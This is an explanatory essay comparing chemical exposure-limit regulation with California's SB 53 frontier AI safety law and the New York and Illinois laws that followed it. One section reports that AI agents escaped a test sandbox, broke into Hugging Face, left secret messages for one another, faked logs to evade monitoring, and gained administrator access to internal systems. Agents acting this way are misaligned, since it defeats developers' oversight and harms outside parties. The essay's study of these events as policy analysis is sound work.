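Beryllium is a light, stiff metal used in aircraft, electronics and nuclear weapons. In some people, breathing tiny amounts sets off an immune reaction that permanently scars the lungs. Beryllium also causes lung cancer. The limit of 2 micrograms dated from 1949, when the Atomic Energy Commission adopted it for its own operations. It reached the 1971 federal tables through an ANSI consensus standard, as did the limits for toluene and benzene.

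OSHA proposed halving the beryllium limit in 1975 but never finished the rule. Evidence kept accumulating that people fell ill at exposures below 2 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and in 1999 the Department of Energy began requiring extra protection at its own sites when exposure reached 0.2 micrograms. A union petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard that same year. OSHA asked for information in 2002 but was still working on a proposal a decade later.

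In February 2012 Materion, the leading American beryllium producer, and the United Steelworkers union sent OSHA a model standard they had written together, with a limit of 0.2 micrograms, a tenth of the existing one. OSHA drew on their text for its proposal of August 2015 and adopted the same limit in the final rule of January 2017. The final rule also covered construction and shipyards, which the proposal had left out.

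In the 1960s, ACGIH's committee had agreed beryllium limits with companies by letter. This time a union was one of the two authors, and OSHA then had to publish the proposal, take evidence from critics and defend the limit under section 6(b). Materion also had its own reasons to want a stricter rule. A producer that has already reduced exposures may gain from a law that makes its customers and competitors do the same, and fewer sick workers mean fewer lawsuits.

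ACGIH had recommended a limit of 0.05 micrograms since 2009, which was more protective than the agreed figure, although it measured the dust somewhat differently. OSHA found that a significant risk would remain at 0.2 micrograms, but concluded that it could not show that 0.1 was feasible in most operations. Joint drafting produced a much better limit than the one from 1971 and probably spared OSHA a long fight over whether industry could comply. The agency still had to go through the rulemaking procedure, which took another five years.

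### California's standing procedure

California's workplace safety programme began with much the same limits as OSHA's. Federal law lets the state set stricter limits but not weaker ones. The state's agency, Cal/OSHA, drafts changes, and a separate Standards Board adopts them.

California's legal goal is almost the same as the federal one. In *Permissible Exposure Limit (PEL) Updates to Title 8, Section 5155, Airborne Contaminants*, a Cal/OSHA presentation to the board, Keating (2018) puts the two nearly identical statutes side by side and recommends federal court decisions as a guide to what "feasible" means in California.

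The main difference is that California treats revision as routine work. A policy document from Cal/OSHA (2007) commits the agency "to periodically update the list" with the help of advisory committees. Keating describes the process as it stood in 2018:

1. Each year, staff choose priorities from a ranking of more than 400 substances. They consider how serious the hazard is, how widely Californian employers use the substance and how much a new limit could improve protection.
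2. State scientists review studies published since the last major review, along with the conclusions of other bodies such as ACGIH and NIOSH.
3. Staff present a summary and a recommended limit at two or more public meetings of a health committee. Its members are experts in toxicology, epidemiology, occupational medicine and industrial hygiene, and they must disclose affiliations that might create a conflict of interest.
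4. Staff settle on a limit after considering the comments, the available controls and the cost, then take it through the state's formal rulemaking process.

California considers ACGIH's current TLV as evidence in this process but does not adopt it automatically. ACGIH therefore cannot change Californian law by revising its list, though Cal/OSHA staff have a reason to look at each revision.

California can also change an exposure limit without adding other requirements. Federal rules on single substances usually require medical checks, training, record-keeping and restricted areas as well. Keating warned the board that federal cost estimates for silica and beryllium might be too high for California's purposes, because they included requirements that changing the limit alone would not impose.

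From 1977 to 2005, California's advisory committee reviewed 10 to 20 substances a year, and Cal/OSHA turned its recommendations into new rules every three to five years. A review does not always produce a stricter limit. By comparison, OSHA had issued full standards with new limits for only 16 agents before its silica and beryllium rules. The state's reviews led to a toluene limit that is a twentieth of the federal one. California also limits n-hexane, a solvent that damages nerves, to 50 ppm, while OSHA allows 500 ppm. Its limit for the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene is 25 ppm. OSHA adopted the same limit in 1989, but a court struck it down, and OSHA still enforces 100 ppm.

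California started from similar figures, under similar statutory language, and changed many of them, so copying a private list did not by itself prevent the limits from being changed. The most obvious difference is that California had a committee and a list of priorities, and regularly returned to both.

One state is weak evidence of how much the procedure mattered. California has more money and staff than most states, its politics favour regulation more, and it only has to show that employers in the state can comply. Other states with their own programmes were also free to depart from federal limits, but Cooper (2010) wrote in *OHSA/NIOSH Permissible limits*, a post to a chemical safety mailing list, that California appeared to be the only one that revised its limits regularly. The legal power to change limits was evidently not enough without an agency willing to use it.

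### Slow in California too

The procedure has also broken down more than once. The California Industrial Hygiene Council, a professional group, says in its presentation *Revising PELs in CA* that the original committee "languished" until 2007. The state then divided the work between a health committee and a feasibility committee. The health committee met 17 times but stopped in 2012, and its membership then fell from 12 to 6. When a key official retired, the agency did not appoint a replacement. By Keating's count, the two committees recommended only 16 new or revised limits between 2006 and 2012. Cal/OSHA revived the health committee in 2016 and abolished the feasibility committee. It planned to hold meetings every three months, according to its *Procedures of the Health Effects Advisory Committee* (2016).

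As in the vinyl chloride case, an emergency could speed up rulemaking. California adopted emergency rules in December 2023 after an outbreak of silicosis among people who cut artificial stone for kitchen worktops. Cal/OSHA's deputy chief for health listed a silica standard among the rules the state completed in 2024 and 2025 (Berg, 2025).

California took much longer to lower its limit for lead, which is on the same list. In 2013 the state's public health department recommended cutting the limit from 50 micrograms per cubic metre to about 2. The new limit, which took effect in January 2025, is 10 micrograms, about five times the recommended level. The federal limit is still 50 micrograms.

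## California's SB 53: a duty to write a safety framework and follow it

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework, and makes it illegal for them to violate that framework. Companies set their own limits, and the law contains no test that a model must pass. For chemicals, by contrast, California's experts review the evidence and the state writes a numerical exposure limit into its regulations.

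The findings at the start of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call safety frameworks an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. The legislature objected that some developers reported too little, so it made the practice compulsory, without copying the contents of any company's document.

### Whom the law covers

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model whose first training run used 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but if its developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the act applies.

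Only a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, needs a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that only a few models were thought to exceed the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other major developers would probably cross it soon. They added that some risky models fell below it, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. US government testers had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

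The act is concerned only with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
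- escaped the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The list omits manipulation of people, one of the four categories in OpenAI's framework.

### What a framework must describe

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the main duty as it now stands in California's code. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

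1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update
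7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The word "approaches" requires little of developers. A framework must include thresholds and discuss outside testers, but the act does not specify where the thresholds should be or require the company to hire testers. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

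The act sets a low minimum standard for frameworks. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a statement of good intentions might not qualify, and a company can be fined for failing to publish a compliant document. But the act does not specify how detailed the protocols must be.

A company can use the first subject on the list to make an outside standard binding on itself. If it promises to follow the standard as it stood on a certain date, it is bound to that text. If it promises to follow the latest version, whoever revises the standard can change the company's legal duty, at least until the company rewrites the promise.

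### How a company's own threshold becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The act does not define these verbs, but each seems to add a separate duty. To implement a framework, a company has to set up the tests, staff and procedures it describes. To comply with it, the company has to follow those procedures for each model, even when that delays a release. Without the duty to comply, the act would mostly be a disclosure law.

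Suppose a company's framework describes a test of 100 tasks involved in making a biological weapon. The company promises not to release a model that completes more than 60 of them unless a filter blocks dangerous requests. A new model completes 70, and the company releases it without the filter. The company has violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, even though the law doesn't mention the 60 tasks or require a filter. California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million.

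If the company also published a report claiming it had followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The case would be much harder to win if the company had promised only "safeguards appropriate to the risk" in its framework. The attorney general would have to prove that releasing the model without a filter was inappropriate, and the company could find experts to disagree. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to take the numbers out of its framework.

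The ban on misleading statements also covers what developers say about how they manage catastrophic risk in general. SB 53 does not directly require a company to keep promises it leaves out of its legal framework, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. But if a company broke such a promise while telling the public it was keeping it, the attorney general might be able to sue over the statement.

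### Weakening a framework lawfully

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the act does not require the new version to be as protective as the old one.

The company in the example could therefore raise its threshold from 60 tasks to 80 before releasing the model. A model that completes 70 would then need no filter. The company would have to publish the new threshold with its reasons, and summarise the risk assessment and the results in its report on the model. If it did so honestly, it would have complied with SB 53 throughout.

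The act does not say whether the old version of a framework still applies between a change and its publication. Because the company has 30 days to publish a change, it could apparently raise the threshold, release the model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later. A court might decide that the old version applies until then, since the act requires companies to comply with a framework that they have published.

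An AI company can relax its threshold with an internal decision and a new web page, whereas OSHA would need a full rulemaking to relax the toluene limit. The company can also tighten its threshold just as quickly when it learns of a new danger, which OSHA cannot do.

The public may not see every detail of a change, because companies can redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

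### What only the legislature can change

In SB 53, the legislature decides who is covered, what counts as a catastrophe and how much a violation can cost, but it leaves companies to decide how safe a model must be.

| Part of the regime | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, tests and safeguards | The company | Publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Schedule for reporting risks from internal use (normally every three months) | The company, if the new schedule is reasonable | Writes to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
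| Use of federal rules in place of state incident reporting | Office of Emergency Services | Adopts a regulation |
| The 10^26 and $500 million thresholds | The legislature | Passes a new law, with yearly advice |
| Definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects, penalties | The legislature | Passes a new law, with no scheduled advice |

SB 53 contains fixed numbers that can become outdated, much as the 1971 exposure limits did. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models. The compute threshold can also make the definition too narrow, because better training methods may produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

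By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check this. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes this annual review as a feedback loop that lets the regulatory framework adapt promptly.

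That is optimistic, because the department can only advise, and only on three definitions. NIOSH also advised a regulator, OSHA, which took 42 years to adopt the silica limit NIOSH recommended. Still, California's legislators will get a report every year, whereas Congress set no timetable for reviewing exposure limits.

The provision on federal standards is also narrow, covering only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules if the federal version is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses to follow the federal version and then breaks it has violated SB 53. If the federal version later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw its acceptance.

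This mechanism covers only the section on incidents, though Tran writes as if it applied to the state's requirements generally. A company cannot use it to avoid having a framework. Congress could still remove the duty to have one by overriding state law, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### Penalties and how the state would learn of a breach

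Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties. The penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The act does not define what counts as a single violation, so it is unclear whether selling access to a model for three months without a promised safeguard would be one violation or many. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face them.

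No agency has to approve frameworks or inspect developers. The attorney general would have to rely mainly on three sources of evidence.

A large developer must publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It also sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

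Incident reports are another source. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents count only once they have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts without such harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that this high threshold reduces the burden on companies but may leave governments with less information about future harms.

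The third source is employees. Before SB 53, a company that released a model in a way that violated its own safety policy might not have broken any law, so an employee who reported it might not have had legal protection. The act makes such a violation illegal and protects staff responsible for managing the risks if they report it to the attorney general or federal authorities. It does not protect contractors, although they may include the outside testers who know a model's weaknesses best.

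### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener first tried a much stricter approach. His SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have created a state board to oversee developers. It would have required developers to undergo independent audits and be able to shut a model down, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences.

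Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that focusing only on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then commissioned a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group.

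Their report of June 2025 emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, and observed that AI companies know more about their own models than anyone else does. ACGIH's committee had the same problem with chemical companies, which could choose how much to tell it. The experts wanted AI companies to share what they knew with policymakers and outside experts. In July, Wiener proposed stronger transparency requirements for SB 53, which he had already introduced (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

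Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it would "formalize practices" that many leading developers already followed. Anthropic also warned that without a law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, and that opponents warned of duplicate reporting and harm to innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to fines of up to $1 million for possible paperwork errors and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. But some prominent opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53, including the investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball.

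Early in September 2025, legislators narrowed the bill again. The Assembly committee's analysis says they did so "to address opposition concerns", and lists these changes among others:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
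- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and substituted the yearly advice on definitions.
- They made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) described the law as weakened by industry lobbying, and the committee's list supports that. Removing audits probably mattered most. A company now writes its own framework, tests its own models and reports on its own compliance, and no independent party has to check any of it.

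### Enforceable promises without a minimum

Supporters can point to two changes. Companies can no longer quietly abandon a published safety commitment if it is in the framework the law requires, and large developers that published little about safety now have to publish something. Tran cites xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing, as an example.

The law only partly addresses Anthropic's worry about competition. A company under pressure can still weaken its safeguards, but it has to do so publicly and give reasons. That may deter some companies, especially if their customers or employees care, but it will not deter one willing to accept the criticism.

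Supporters also value the information the law produces. Singer and Phillips-Robins call it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", with requirements whose details companies can fill in as they establish best practices. If legislators later set standards themselves, they can compare several companies' thresholds, test results and incidents. OSHA had no comparable information in 1971, when it copied hundreds of limits without examining the evidence for each.

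Critics object that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, and the text supports their objection. A company that fully follows a lax framework complies, while a company that violates a strict one even once breaks the law, though its models may still be safer.

Supporters' best reply is that standards can come later, once there is better evidence. But the US Senate committee that accepted imperfect exposure limits in 1970 also expected regulators to keep improving them, and most never changed. SB 53 requires a yearly review of whom the law covers, but not of whether the companies' thresholds are good enough.

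### What New York and Illinois copied and changed

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices affect AI governance well beyond the state. Two other states have already passed versions of SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the Washington think tank the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ mainly in how closely the state supervises companies.

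| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
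| Federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if they require equivalent audits |

New York's legislature originally wanted to go much further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a reduced version that December, after pressure from the technology industry (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The state also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

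That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer bans models because of the risk they pose, but a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and contacts, before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The act repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, which could make a vague framework easier to challenge.

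New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers will pay for it. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider requiring companies to report or publish more. California gave no agency such a general power. But New York's act does not explicitly let the office set safety thresholds, so companies still set them.

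Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it otherwise closely mirrors SB 53. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

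*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor should notice if a company released a model without a filter that its framework required. But if the company had first raised its threshold from 60 tasks to 80 and published its reasons, the auditor would have no violation to report.

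More states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. When Illinois's law was signed, Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois already account for about 40% of the American AI market. Similar laws spare companies from conflicting rules. But all three laws use the same fixed numbers, which are a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue, and 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the compute threshold stops identifying the riskiest models, all three legislatures will have to replace it.

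## SB 53 in its first year: the Hugging Face breach and proposals for state-set standards

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the act did not require OpenAI to report the breach. By early December the governor had signed two supporting laws and published proposals for safety standards set by the state. But the legislature had not yet changed the definition of a reportable incident or set a minimum standard for companies' frameworks.

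### A dispute over what a framework promised

The first public accusation under the act came in February, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

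Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own staff's judgement to decide that the model lacked it.

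To win the case, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had misread its own document or, if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, prove that the model had an ability nobody can measure reliably. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release and publishing a reason for the change, which SB 53 allows. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

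The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

### The breach and the reporting threshold

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. OpenAI then publicly disclosed its role, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed breaches by their own models.

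SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The act defines this as any one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
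4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

No deaths or injuries were reported from the breach, so it did not count as a loss of control under the act, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The reported harm was also far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that the act treats as catastrophic. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

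Snow's conclusion is least obvious for the fourth kind of incident, deception. The act excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so KQED was wrong to report that the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to evade OpenAI's monitoring. The state could still reasonably decide that cheating on a test did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but the act does not define how large an increase is material.

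METR published its report in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. The Office of Emergency Services still defended the threshold in September, telling Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The office's argument has some merit, since a duty to report every minor intrusion could make the serious cases harder to spot. But under the current definition, a company can lose control of its models repeatedly without having to tell the state, provided nobody is hurt and the deception clause does not apply. The developer also decides first whether an incident qualifies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

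The act's yearly review might not have caught this problem, because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can change.

### Who learned what, and how

Much of what outsiders know about the breach comes from an investigation by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. OpenAI allowed the investigation and set its limits. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the safeguards related to the incident, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

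Scott Wiener, the senator behind both California bills, believes that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener has an interest in making it. But SB 1047 would have required independent audits, so outsiders would not have depended entirely on OpenAI's permission. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it.

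On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but leave out other worrying events. California's attorney general has since alleged that a group of OpenAI's experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. That would not be a serious incident under the definition, because the systems did not belong to a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security. Still, the wording shows how a company can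 support a stricter law while influencing its scope.

### How the frameworks moved

The statute stayed the same, but companies repeatedly changed their own rules. Anthropic issued at least five new versions of its policy between late February and July. In May, OpenAI's framework for regulators tightened the company's definition of severe harm but left out the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

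In the February dispute, OpenAI left the wording of its promise about safeguards for High-level cyber models unchanged but published an interpretation under which GPT-5.3-Codex did not need those safeguards. If the Midas Project read the original correctly, this loosened the rule. OpenAI said the wording had been unclear. In August the company began rewriting its safety rules again, this time because of the breach.

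The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points, according to KQED. Some of these changes may have come before SB 53 took effect. The act would not have prevented any of them, because it lets companies weaken their frameworks.

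These frameworks are clearly not frozen in the way the 1971 exposure limits were, but frequent revision does not mean steady improvement.

### Lawsuits under older laws

The breach led to two lawsuits in November, both based on California's general law against unfair competition. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order rather than damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups could not sue for SB 53's penalties because only the attorney general can.

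The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by early September. At the end of that month, his office announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws behind those two claims but not SB 53. The act could still play a role, because a breach of another statute can support a claim of unfair competition in California.

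Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He also accuses the company of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the conduct that SB 53 prohibits. But Bonta can challenge the danger itself under nuisance law, even if OpenAI's framework did not cover it.

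OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office says the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Under a broader reporting duty, the state might have received much of this information without demanding it.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

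### From company plans to state standards

In September Governor Newsom signed two laws that create a system for checking AI companies' safety claims. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

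On 18 September Newsom set deadlines for putting both laws into practice. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its first tasks under the auditor law. It also told the agency to study at least four possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws:

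- making large developers host verification organisations inside their labs for regular audits
- requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works
- extending incident reporting to cover loss-of-control events like those companies had recently disclosed

Under the second of these amendments, the verification organisations themselves would have judged whether the standards for checking a framework were adequate. That could have given private bodies considerable power over what counted as safe, much as OSHA's reliance on ACGIH's list did in 1989.

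The recommendations the state released on 18 November would give the government a larger role. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent organisations test models and verify safety throughout training, development and release. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

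The agency prepared the report with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. If legislators adopted the report's central proposal, California would treat AI companies more like employers that use toluene. Companies could still write their own frameworks, but they would also have to meet a state-written minimum.

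In early December 2026 the measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Practical effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's framework and reporting duties | Law, in force since January 2026 | Companies must follow thresholds they set themselves |
| SB 813, verification organisations | Law, signed September 2026 | The state is preparing a certification system |
| AB 1405, AI auditors | Law, signed September 2026 | The state is preparing its register |
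| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force since 18 September 2026 | State agencies have deadlines; companies have no new duties |
| State-set standards, compulsory outside testing and shutdown powers | Proposals of 18 November 2026 | None |
| Wider incident reporting | Proposal of 18 November 2026 | None |

California responded to the breach much faster than OSHA usually responds to evidence about a chemical. Detailed proposals appeared about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, while OSHA took 39 years to publish a proposal on silica after NIOSH recommended a lower limit. But a proposal does not change the rules by itself, and the federal silica limit stayed the same for two and a half years after OSHA published its proposal.

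OSHA's response to vinyl chloride sets a higher standard for speed. OSHA imposed an emergency limit less than 11 weeks after Goodrich reported its workers' deaths, and a permanent one within nine months. It had more reason to hurry, because the workers had died of a rare cancer, while the Hugging Face breach caused no known injuries. The agency also had legal authority to impose emergency limits. SB 53 gives California no equivalent authority over AI models, although the November recommendations would.

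### Support, objections and the risk of acting early

The governor's office published reactions to the recommendations the next day, all of them favourable, in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, supports combining government-set minimum standards with independent checks, and asks Newsom to call a special legislative session. It also supports a proposal to count companies as large developers if they invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue. That would cover well-funded companies with few sales, which SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold leaves out.

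Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it left legislators to decide who would choose the verification organisations and who would pay them. Those decisions could determine how independent the checks are, because a developer that can choose and replace its own verifier may look for a lenient one, even if every verifier meets the state's standards.

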